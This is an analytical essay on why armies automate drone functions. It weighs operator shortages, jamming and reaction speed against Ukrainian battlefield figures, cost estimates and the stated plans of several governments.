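If armies automate their drones mainly because they lack operators, training more operators should slow the change. More training would make little difference if the main reason is that jamming cuts operators off from their drones, or that people react too slowly. Each motive should lead an army to automate a different task first.

An army short of operators should first automate whatever takes up most of their time, which is usually flying to and from the target or watching the ground. If jamming is the main problem, the army should start with the final approach, because jammers are often near valuable targets. An army that needs faster reactions should start with air defence, where a target may be gone within seconds.

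| Main motive | What an army should automate first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Transit and reconnaissance | Units with plenty of pilots want autonomy just as much |
| Jamming | The final approach | Pilots use autonomy even when their link is secure |
| Speed | Air defence and interception | Armies automate slow tasks first |

Ukraine has all three problems at once. This makes it a useful test of which one drives autonomy, but the results are hard to interpret because the same software can help with more than one problem. Technical difficulty also affects what gets automated first. Autopilots have long been able to follow a route on a map, so engineers might have automated transit early regardless of what armies wanted most.

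### How much last-mile autonomy improves the hit rate

The best-known evidence on the final approach comes from Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviewees said autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. One or two drones could then do a job that had taken eight or nine.

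This is last-mile autonomy, so a pilot still has to find the target first. "Success" also has a loose meaning. Operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank but may miss the weak spot where a hit would destroy it.

Bondar gives no flight records, and some of her interviewees sell the software, though she says that people from several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers. She describes a three- to fourfold gain, but the midpoints of her two ranges, 15 and 75 percent, differ by a factor of five. She also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without the software, so it would only about double their success rate.

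Smith (2026), in *Ukraine's autonomous weapons makers push for industrial scale*, reports a newer figure based on a count of flights. Major Maksym Gromov's unit launched 608 autonomous Lupynis drones in five months, and 436 of them (72 percent) hit their targets. Of those hits, 284 were on moving vehicles and personnel, which are especially hard for a pilot to strike. The count starts at launch, so it should include drones lost on the way. But Gromov was speaking at an event organised by two drone technology companies, The Fourth Law and Odd Systems, and Smith gives no hit rate for the unit's ordinary drones.

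Pilots in other units were much less impressed. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, quotes an experienced officer who said that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed". Pixel lock is a simple form of last-mile autonomy that follows a patch of the camera picture. The officer said it made drones far less effective except against certain targets, which Watling lists as air defence systems, other drones and jammer antennas, because they have fairly regular outlines.

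Software improvements may explain some of the disagreement. Watling did his interviews in August 2025, before most or all of Gromov's flights. In the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian startup says its drones could work on their own*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, says his company's module follows the outline of a particular vehicle instead of a group of pixels.

Both accounts could also be right about the same software. Suppose a good pilot hits 70 percent of targets when the video holds and none when it fails, while target lock hits 50 percent either way. The pilot does better on a clear link, but the software does better overall if jamming cuts the video on more than about 29 percent of flights. The officer's comment is therefore good evidence for the jamming motive, because his pilots wanted the software mainly for flights when they would otherwise lose control. Saving labour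 would have been a reason to use it on a clear link too.

### Fewer flights for each hit

Last-mile autonomy saves labour even if nobody buys it for that purpose. The average number of flights needed for one hit is:

flights per hit = 1 ÷ success rate

A hit takes about 6.7 flights at a 15 percent hit rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent. The table uses an assumed 30 minutes of pilot time per flight.

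| Who or what flies the final approach | Success rate | Flights per hit | Pilot time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot | 15% | 6.7 | 200 minutes |
| Highly skilled pilot | 40% | 2.5 | 75 minutes |
| Software, Bondar's midpoint | 75% | 1.3 | 40 minutes |
| Software, Gromov's unit | 72% | 1.4 | 42 minutes |

With the software, a typical pilot's time per hit falls by a factor of five, although each pilot still supervises one drone. An army with 1,000 such pilots would get as many hits as one with 5,000 pilots and no software. The software cuts highly skilled pilots' time per hit by a little under half, so it helps most in an army that has to rely on beginners.

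Autonomy may also shorten training. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. But they still have to fly the drone to the target area by hand, so this training would replace only part of a Ukrainian FPV course.

The causes of failed strikes show why the motives for autonomy are hard to separate. Bondar lists four: the difficulty of flying an FPV drone, jamming, hills and buildings that block the radio signal, and moving targets. The difficulty of flying is partly a staffing problem, since an army with enough good pilots would suffer less from it. Jamming and blocked signals are problems with the radio link. Moving targets are partly a problem of speed. Bondar says the video can reach the pilot two to three seconds late, and a truck moving at 80 kilometres an hour travels about 44 metres in two seconds.

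Last-mile autonomy helps with all four. Some Russian jammers protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross in about 11 seconds. Software that locks on from further away can guide the drone for those seconds without a link, and it does not need a skilled pilot or video with little delay.

### Drones that nobody can jam

Fibre-optic drones help separate the jamming motive for autonomy from the staffing motive. According to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, each drone trails a cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. It has no radio link to jam, but it still needs its own pilot. If jamming were the only reason armies wanted autonomy, an army with enough of these drones should lose interest in it.

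Both armies now use fiber-optic drones in large numbers. They account for 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). A Ukrainian drone operator in Kharkiv Oblast put the Russian share in his area at 90 percent, according to Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber-optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast in 2026* (2026).

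Russia first used fibre-optic drones at scale in August 2024, but investment in autonomy has continued. Ten months later, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, described a race between Russia and Ukraine to develop drones with AI. A later ISW update relays a claim by a source of the Russian state news agency TASS that Russia is testing software that lets one operator run several FPV drones and shortens training by one to two months. Both benefits would save labour, and Russia wants them even though it has more people than Ukraine.

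This does not prove that staffing is the other motive, because fibre-optic drones have drawbacks that autonomy might also solve. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, the analyst Samuel Bendett says that the spool makes a drone larger, heavier and slower. Soldiers in the same article complain of short range and long preparation. Cables have since grown from 20 or 30 kilometres to 50 in Kharkiv Oblast, but some of Ukraine's bombers have targets farther away. A cable also does not protect the pilot, who has to stay still while flying and whom the enemy can find and attack.

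Fibre-optic drones are also less plentiful in Ukraine than the National Guard's figure suggests. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), an officer in one of the Guard's brigades says that direct state supply meets at most about a third of units' demand. Supply has risen quickly since then. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026) reports 374,000 deliveries in 2025 and more than 92 percent as many in under four months of 2026. At that pace Ukraine would receive about a million in 2026, roughly 15 percent of the seven million drones Matlack and Gill expect it to build. Most Ukrainian drones would still depend on a radio link or software.

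The kinds of autonomy that armies keep buying are better evidence of their motives than the total amount they buy. Target lock for radio-controlled drones does much the same job as a fibre-optic cable, so continued demand for it is consistent with a shortage of cable. Software that lets one operator run several drones does a different job, and armies should still want it even if every drone had a cable. Armies could test this more cleanly by offering target lock for fibre-optic drones. Jamming could not explain any demand for it there, and the officer quoted by Watling suggests that there would be little.

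### Reconnaissance, transit and intelligence work

Andrii Chulyk, who runs Sine Engineering, estimates that reconnaissance makes up 70 to 80 percent of the need for autonomy. This seems to favour the staffing explanation, because his company's software frees the pilot from most of the flying. But the company sells that software, and Chulyk does not say whether he is counting drones, flights or requests from units. Demand for automatic reconnaissance may also come from jamming rather than a shortage of pilots, because a drone that finds its own way can keep working when satellite navigation is blocked. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that navigate by spotting landmarks.

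Ukraine's long-range attack drones show that jamming can also lead an army to automate transit. They have to cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border, and their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. An onboard computer locates the drone by comparing the camera picture with stored maps. Yet on the Lyutyi, one of the most successful models, a person still does most of the final approach. Jamming is clearly a reason for the software, but the jamming explanation predicts that the final approach would be automated before transit.

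Staffing better explains the automated bomber flights of Lasar's Group. It also best explains some automation on the ground. A Ukrainian program called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian conversations and picks out names and places. This work would otherwise need large teams of analysts, and jamming has little to do with why it was automated. Griselda's founder told Bondar that the program cuts the labour by 99 percent, though he may be exaggerating.

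Software has taken over less of the work of watching drone video. Ukraine's VEZHA system can prioritize a stream showing combat over one showing an empty field, but people still did most of the identifying and recording when Bondar wrote. These savings are among support personnel, so the supervision ratio does not include them.

### Interception

Speed should matter most against aircraft. If an interceptor crew can see a drone from 2 kilometres away, it reaches them in 40 seconds at 180 kilometres an hour and in 16 seconds at 450. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that Russia's new jet-powered drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, leave defenders less time to react.

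The Fourth Law sells a module that scans the sky for Shaheds. According to Euromaidan Press, it detects them at twice the range of the human eye and marks them to show the pilot where to fly. If that is right, the crew in the example would have 32 seconds against the faster drone instead of 16. The software gives the pilot more time but does not replace him. The company's Maksym Savanevskyi predicts that Ukrainian manufacturers will field fully automatic systems for destroying Shaheds by the end of 2026.

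Azhnyuk's company's forecasts have been too optimistic before. In 2025 it suggested that its drones might fly missions without a pilot by the end of the year. That September, Azhnyuk told the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua that he expected most drones at the front to have systems like his within six to nine months. About six months later, Gromov was still saying that automatic guidance for the final approach would transform the battlefield if even half of the drones Ukraine bought had it.

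Automation of interception has lagged behind automation of transit and the final approach, contrary to what the speed explanation predicts. A small drone against an open sky is hard to spot, which may explain the delay. Crews are also in short supply, so a successful automatic interceptor would save labour as well as time, and its success would not show which benefit mattered more.

### What autonomy costs

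Prices help show which kinds of autonomy an army would buy even if it had enough pilots. The Fourth Law's target-lock module costs about $50 to $100. If a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time and a $600 drone with the module hits 75 percent, the drones used for each hit would cost about $3,300 without the module and $800 with it. The module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate to only 18 percent, so an army with unlimited pilots would still want it because it would save drones.

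Full autonomy is harder to justify. Chulyk estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a piloted night FPV drone with target lock. If both hit 75 percent of the time, each hit would cost about $3,300 with a $2,500 autonomous drone and $930 with the piloted one. The autonomous drone would save 40 minutes of pilot time per hit for an extra $2,400, or $3,600 per hour saved, which would be worth paying only if an army were extremely short of pilots.

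An autonomous drone can be cheaper to use when piloted drones usually fail. Sine Engineering argues that one automated FPV drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on hard missions. At $700 each, ten simpler drones would cost $7,000, much more than one autonomous drone. Heavy jamming is probably what makes many of these missions hard. At current prices, jamming is therefore a stronger reason than staffing to pay for a drone that finds its own targets, unless a pilot's time is worth far more than his pay. Savanevskyi would rather add target lock to the inexpensive radio-controlled drones that units already have, and claims it makes them two to four times as effective. The Fourth Law sells that option, while Sine Engineering sells software for the more autonomous one.

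Chulyk's price is also an estimate for something armies do not yet use widely. Militarnyi judged in August 2026 that neither side had widely fielded true swarms, in which drones share information and reassign tasks among themselves.

### Why ground robots lag behind

Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had not yet tackled autonomous ground navigation in practice, even though Ukraine is desperately short of infantry. If staffing alone drove autonomy, autonomous ground robots should have progressed rapidly there. Oleh Fedoryshyn of the robot maker DevDroid compares the problem to the one Tesla faced, saying the company took ten years to make a car autopilot work on marked roads.

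Remote control already provides much of what Ukraine wants from ground robots. Near Lyptsi in December 2024, its forces attacked without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, and people controlled all of the robots remotely. By April 2026, Ukraine had captured a Russian position without infantry, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). Replacing a soldier in a trench with a driver in the rear keeps the soldier out of danger whether or not the robot can steer itself.

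Automating the driving would also save few people at present. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, or about 245 a day. If each mission occupied one driver for five hours, about 150 drivers working eight-hour shifts could cover them all. By comparison, Ukraine has an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 drone pilots. Automated driving would also not replace the people who load, repair and recover the robots.

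Speed is little reason to automate ground robots either. Watling reports that a robot moving at 12 to 15 kilometres an hour can cope with a two-second delay in its driver's video, since it travels only 7 or 8 metres in that time. An FPV drone at 100 kilometres an hour would travel about 56 metres and probably crash. A lost link is a better reason to automate a ground robot's driving, and DevDroid's robots already drive themselves only when that happens.

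### Which motive explains which function

Staffing best explains why armed forces automate long tasks that require little judgement. Jamming best explains why they automate the final approach to a target, and speed may come to explain why they automate interception.

| Function | Main motive | Other reasons | How far Ukraine has automated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying bombers and reconnaissance drones to an area | Staffing | Jamming of satellite navigation | In use |
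| Flying long-range attack drones | Jamming and distance | Staffing | In use, often with a person on the final approach |
| Final approach of FPV drones | Jamming | Pilot skill, moving targets, cost | In use on a minority of drones |
| Interception | Speed | Staffing | Software helps to find the target |
| Sorting intercepted messages | Staffing | Speed | In use |
| Driving ground robots | Lost links | Staffing | Short stretches only |

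More pilots would probably slow the spread of one-to-many control, because a unit with a pilot for every bomber has less reason to assign one pilot to five. They would do little to slow last-mile autonomy, because doubling the number of typical pilots would at most double the number of hits, while a $100 module might multiply it by five, and an army at war would want both. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also describes electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy, and recruiting more pilots does not restore a broken link.

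More cable would reduce the need for target lock on short flights, but each drone would still need its own pilot, so an army short of people would want software to do the flying. Neither more pilots nor more cable would help much against a jet-powered drone that arrives before the crew can react.

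## Whether fewer personnel gives a lasting advantage

An army that needs fewer people to do the same fighting should suffer fewer casualties, last longer in a war of attrition, depend less on conscription and spend less on pay and pensions. These gains are largest while the enemy still needs more people. Once the enemy copies the technology, the remaining advantage depends on whether each side runs short of operators, drones or money first.

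### What an army saves

An army that loses soldiers faster than it replaces them can continue for only a limited time:

months left = soldiers it can afford to lose ÷ (monthly losses − monthly recruits)

Suppose a country's army can shrink by 100,000 soldiers before it must stop fighting. It loses 25,000 a month and recruits 20,000, so it can continue for 20 months. If machines prevent a tenth of its losses, the monthly shortfall drops from 5,000 to 2,500 and it can continue for 40 months. If they prevent a fifth, it can continue indefinitely. A modest reduction in casualties therefore matters most to an army that is only just failing to replace its losses. An army that already recruits enough would save lives but would not be able to fight for longer.

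Machines can also reduce how long the enemy can keep fighting by raising its losses. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that Russia lost 46,230 soldiers in September 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). Russia has still avoided another nationwide mobilisation. It offers money, sets regional quotas, pressures businesses, and enlists students, reservists and foreigners. A government that goes to such lengths to recruit would benefit from needing fewer soldiers, even if its population is large.

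Financial savings take longer to appear. Soldiers need housing and pensions as well as pay, and the UK Government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets aside £9 billion over ten years for military housing, or about £0.9 billion a year, compared with about £1.25 billion a year for autonomous systems. Cutting a post saves its future pay but not the pension its holder has already earned. The savings may also stay in the defence budget, since American commanders used the extra surveillance that drones provided instead of cutting staff.

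### Who gains most

A small country gains more than a large one if it lacks people but can obtain enough machines. Suppose a small country has 10,000 operators, a large one has 30,000, and each has 50,000 drones. Both adopt the same software at the same time.

| Supervision ratio on both sides | Small country's usable drones | Large country's usable drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
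| 5 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

The small country catches up without better technology, because the large one runs out of drones before operators. But the large country could restore its three-to-one advantage by building another 100,000 drones. Once software has ended the shortage of operators, the side that can build more drones has the advantage.

Agris Kipurs, who runs the Latvian drone maker Origin Robotics, says that NATO's smaller members on Russia's border need autonomy because they do not have enough infantry. His argument appears in Magyar Hírlap's *A háború jövője egyetlen katona kezében lesz*, a Hungarian summary of a Business Insider article. He sells drones, but his reasoning fits the example if those countries or their allies can produce enough drones.

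Producing drones requires chips and software as well as airframes. Fitting The Fourth Law's $50 to $100 target-lock module to all seven million drones that Ukraine may build in 2026 would cost $350 million to $700 million. A country that cannot make the chips in these modules would depend less on recruits but more on foreign suppliers. Robert Tollast of RUSI expects the choice of components to matter more than the drone's shape. He also cites evidence that Russian salvos of hundreds of drones are less efficient than smaller salvos, because Russia lacks suitable software to plan them.

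Rich states save more money by replacing soldiers because their soldiers cost more. Suppose a machine costs $200,000 a year, including repairs and replacement, and does the work of three soldiers. A state that spends $100,000 a year on each soldier saves $100,000. A state that spends $20,000 on each would pay $140,000 more for the machine than for the soldiers. If the machine's price fell to $50,000 a year, the poorer state would save money too, though only $10,000. Poorer states therefore share the advantage only if the machines become cheap enough.

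### Ukraine's figures for autumn 2026

The clearest recent figures come from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the country's military drone branch. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, reported 710,564 missions from September to November 2026, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026). About 435,700 were strike missions and the rest were reconnaissance. He claimed that the missions killed or wounded 50,289 Russian soldiers, and said that 82 of his own soldiers died.

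Brovdi calculates from these totals that there were 613 Russian casualties for every soldier he lost. But only the Russian total includes the wounded. His force reported killed and wounded Russians separately in summer 2025, and 58 percent of these casualties were deaths, according to *Madyar sums up 100 days leading Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025), a Censor.NET report. If the share was the same in autumn 2026, the force killed about 29,200 Russians, or 356 for each of its own dead.

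That ratio would still be extraordinary, but it rests on the force's own count. LB.ua's *Сили безпілотних систем з вересня уразили майже 188 тисяч цілей* (2026) reports Brovdi's claim that the results passed verification in Delta, the Ukrainian military's situational-awareness system. This verification may prevent some double counting, but it is not independent. Video can also show that a drone hit a soldier without showing whether he died.

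The ratio also excludes deaths among the Ukrainian infantry who hold the ground in front of the drone crews. Apart from long-range attacks, most of the force's strikes land less than 1.5 kilometres from the line of contact. An officer from one of its brigades told Reuters that infantry often act as observers and leave the killing to drones. The infantry still have to be there. If, purely for illustration, 2,000 of them died supporting the same operations, adding their deaths to the 82 already counted would lower the ratio from 356 to 14.

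Most of the increase in reported Russian casualties came from flying more strike missions. In its first 100 days under Brovdi in 2025, the force flew about 1,980 strike missions a day and reported 185 Russian casualties a day. In autumn 2026, the daily figures were about 4,790 and 553. Strike missions rose by a factor of 2.4 while reported casualties tripled, so the number of missions per casualty fell from about 11 to 9. Brovdi's totals do not include the number of personnel in either period, so they cannot show how much output per person rose.

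His cost figures are also incomplete. He puts the average cost of killing or wounding a Russian soldier at $1,050, falling to $859 in November. At $500 per FPV drone, $1,050 would buy only two, yet the force flew about nine strike missions for each casualty. The figure may cover only the drones and munitions used against people, since many of those missions attacked vehicles or buildings and some used bombers that can fly again. It is too low to include much of the pay of the crews, mechanics and analysts, so it is weak evidence on whether an army with fewer people would be cheaper.

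The force's small size can also be misleading. Tollast notes that each operator relies on drivers, engineers, and specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare, although people often describe the force as less than 5 percent of Ukraine's military.

### Bronk's warning to NATO

The airpower analyst Justin Bronk argues in RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* (August 2025) that NATO armies should not rely on drones as heavily as Ukraine does, because Russia has the world's most formidable defences against them. Russian vehicles carry jammers, netting and extra armour, infantry learn to shoot at drones, and Russian forces hunt the operators. Bronk writes that in most cases only a small fraction of Ukraine's drones reached their targets.

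Relying on one kind of weapon makes the enemy's planning easier. An enemy threatened with drones, artillery, aircraft and tanks has to divide its money and training among four defences, but it can concentrate on one if it faces almost nothing but drones. Bronk thinks Russia has increasingly specialised in stopping drones as Ukraine has used more of them to make up for shortages of soldiers, ammunition and conventional equipment.

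He also points out that drones depend on other weapons. Minefields restrict where Russian troops can move, and artillery and missiles force them to spread out, which makes them easier for drones to pick off. An army that bought drones instead of artillery might therefore get worse results than Ukraine does from the same drones. In mid-2025 Ukraine was a world leader in using drones but was still slowly losing ground, and Russia's invasion force was larger than at any time since 2022.

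The autumn 2026 figures partly weigh against Bronk's argument. If they are roughly right, drones caused far more casualties than a year earlier despite Russia's defences. The force also needed slightly fewer strike missions for each casualty, although better defences should have raised that number. But Russia may have sent more infantry into the open, which would have given the drones easier targets. After November's record, Brovdi linked the rise in Russian losses to more frequent infantry assaults.

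Bronk still wants NATO to use drones. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, he says they help to get "high-end weapon systems through to target." For example, cheap decoys could exhaust Russia's air defences so that crewed aircraft can attack with guided bombs, which cost about $20,000 to $30,000 each and can destroy armoured vehicles and command posts. This would also spare infantry, as long as NATO could first gain control of the air. Ukraine has no comparable air force, so his advice applies mainly to countries that can still choose how much to rely on drones.

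### When both sides automate

In the earlier example, two rival armies had 1,000 operators and 10,000 drones each. The table shows the effect of new software that raises the supervision ratio from one to five, and adds the number of interceptors each side would need against the other's drones.

| Who has the software | A's usable drones | B's usable drones | A's share of the total | Interceptors A needs | Interceptors B needs |
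|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A only | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Both | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last two columns assume that each side needs two interceptors for every attacking drone, the ratio Zelenskyy expected Ukraine to need against Shaheds. The two sides' relative strength is the same as at the start, but each now faces five times as many drones and needs five times as many interceptors. Soldiers on both sides could be in more danger than before, even though both sides' software has improved.

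Defence can also use up the labour that automation saved. If one crew member can launch ten interceptors during an attack, each side needs 200 people to launch 2,000 and 1,000 people to launch 10,000. Launching the larger number would therefore take 800 more people, unless software also let each person launch five times as many.

Both sides could instead stay at 1,000 drones and cut their operators from 1,000 to 200, which would preserve the savings without increasing the danger. But either side could then gain a five-to-one advantage by bringing its operators back, the same temptation as in the two-state game described earlier. The savings are more likely to last if either side cannot afford more drones.

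Some Chinese military theorists expect a large reward for having more drones. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, describes an article of 17 March 2026 in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, which proposes winning through large drone swarms. Its authors cite Lanchester's square law, a mathematical model of combat:

fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

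With equally good drones, a side with 5,000 would have 25 times the strength of a side with 1,000. In the model, it could destroy all 1,000 and still have about 4,900 left. Under the same law, a small country can't easily make up for having fewer drones by having better ones, because if its enemy has three times as many, each of its own has to be nine times as effective to match it.

The law assumes that every unit can find and attack any enemy unit. That might roughly describe a battle between two fleets of interceptors, but most FPV drones attack soldiers and vehicles, not one another. Five times as many FPV drones might do only about five times as much damage, or less if several hit the same target. In either case, the advantage disappears when the rival has as many drones of the same quality.

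A temporary lead can still matter if an army uses it before its rival catches up. An army that could use five times as many drones for six months might capture ground that its rival could not retake after catching up. If neither side can break through, the fighting in those six months may only add casualties, and the rival will have seen what to copy.

### What governments say they are doing

Two countries may have similar programmes because both drew the same lessons from Ukraine, so similarity alone does not prove that one is reacting to the other. The evidence of a reaction is stronger when a government names a rival's weapon or activity as its reason, or buys something whose only purpose is to counter it.

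Russia and Ukraine provide the clearest case. The defences Bronk describes and Rubicon's hunt for Ukrainian drone operators are both direct responses to Ukraine's drones. Saving labour is also a reported aim, at least for the multi-drone software that a TASS source described. But Russia is not planning for a smaller army. According to Ukrainian intelligence, its General Staff is prepared to mobilise about 300,000 people in 2026 and another 300,000 in 2027 if necessary.

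China has publicised higher ratios of drones to operators than Russia. On 20 January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) and Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026). The state-owned electronics company CETC claims one person can control a swarm of 96, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). CETC's engineers say their drones can complete a mission together without any signal.

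DroneXL (2026) advises caution about the figure of 200, because "controlling" a swarm from one screen usually means supervising it as a mission commander. The claims also come from state media and a state-owned company, and neither supplies evidence from combat. Both advertise how few people a swarm needs, but the PLA Daily article emphasises the value of having many drones. China may be responding to jamming in Ukraine more than to a particular American programme, since its tests focus on swarms that keep working when links fail.

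The Pentagon's programme to buy small attack drones gives squads a new weapon without removing soldiers from them. However, some American generals, such as Rainey and Kwast, have cited personnel savings as a reason for automation. Work's 2016 remarks about competitors show that rivals influence American thinking, but they are not evidence that the drone purchases respond to any particular Chinese or Russian system.

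The UK Government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review set a more specific target for the army, saying that a "20-40-40" mix was likely to be necessary. Crewed vehicles and aircraft would make up 20 percent and control another 40 percent, which would be reusable platforms such as drones that survive repeated missions. The remaining 40 percent would be consumables such as shells, missiles and single-use attack drones. If the percentages refer to numbers of platforms, each crewed platform would control two reusable ones, far fewer than the 200 drones per soldier that China advertises.

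Britain's 2026 investment plan commits over £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. The government lists readiness, lethality, "significantly increasing mass" and exports as reasons for the shift to autonomy, but not a smaller army. It intends to have 76,000 regular soldiers in the early 2030s, up from the minimum of 73,000 set in the Strategic Defence Review. RUSI's commentary on the review notes that it recommended no cut in regular personnel despite its investment in new technology. Britain therefore wants each soldier to achieve more, and its stated goal is to make the army ten times more lethal.

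The Royal Navy comes closer to citing personnel as a reason. The review proposes using more reservists as complex systems become easier to operate, freeing regular sailors for front-line work. It also suggests exploring a "minimally crewed or autonomous" successor to the Type 45 destroyer. This is partly a plan to move people to other jobs, though such a ship could also reduce total personnel. The House of Lords Library reports a long-term decline in Britain's trained military strength, which gives ministers a reason to want such ships even if they do not present them as a solution to recruitment problems.

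Britain also has one programme, Atlantic Bastion, that openly responds to a rival. It combines frigates with uncrewed vessels and underwater sensors, and the government says it created the programme "in direct response" to increased Russian underwater activity. Britain's army drones fit the description of parallel modernisation better, because the plan repeatedly refers to lessons from Ukraine. They could be used against Russia, but the government does not present each one as a response to a Russian drone.

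Sweden announced its drone swarm on 13 January 2025. Defence minister Pål Jonson said Saab had spent 12 months developing a system that would let one soldier control up to 100 small drones, according to Janes. He attributed the fast development to experience in Ukraine. A Saab spokesperson told C4ISRNET's *Sweden unveils drone swarm to be paired with ground troops* (2025) that the operator could assign tasks from a mobile phone. Tom's Hardware's *Swedish Army's AI drone swarm tech* reports that people without pilot training can use it easily. That could save training time.

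A year later Sweden decided to spend more than SEK 4 billion on unmanned systems, including attack and reconnaissance drones. The Swedish Ministry of Defence's *More than SEK 5.3 billion to enhance drone and space capabilities* (2026) cites the experience of Ukraine and the need for greater combat power as reasons for the purchase, but does not mention reducing personnel. Under the order, the attack drones will arrive five to six years earlier than planned, so the war has changed Sweden's timetable.

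| Country | Do officials give saving personnel as a reason? | Evidence of reacting to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Yes, in one reported software programme | Strong for defences against Ukrainian drones |
| China | Implied by "one soldier" claims, but theorists stress numbers | Limited; lessons from Ukraine are also plausible |
| United States | Yes, by some generals | General concern about rivals |
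| Britain | Partly in the Navy; not in the case for more autonomy | Strong for Atlantic Bastion, weaker for army drones |
| Sweden | Not in the January 2026 announcement | Mainly lessons from Ukraine |

Spending on anti-drone defences is better evidence that countries are reacting to their rivals than spending on swarms, because an anti-drone weapon has little use unless someone else has drones. Britain plans to spend over £750 million on short-range protection against drones. In October 2025 Sweden brought forward its anti-drone purchases by eight years, and a minister cited "the growing threat from drones" (Swedish Government's *More than SEK 5 billion for increased anti-drone capabilities and Gripen capabilities* (2025)). On 4 January 2026 Chinese television showed a naval unit practising against waves of attack drones. As in the example of the two armies, demand for defences can rise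 even if none of these countries has copied a rival's swarm.
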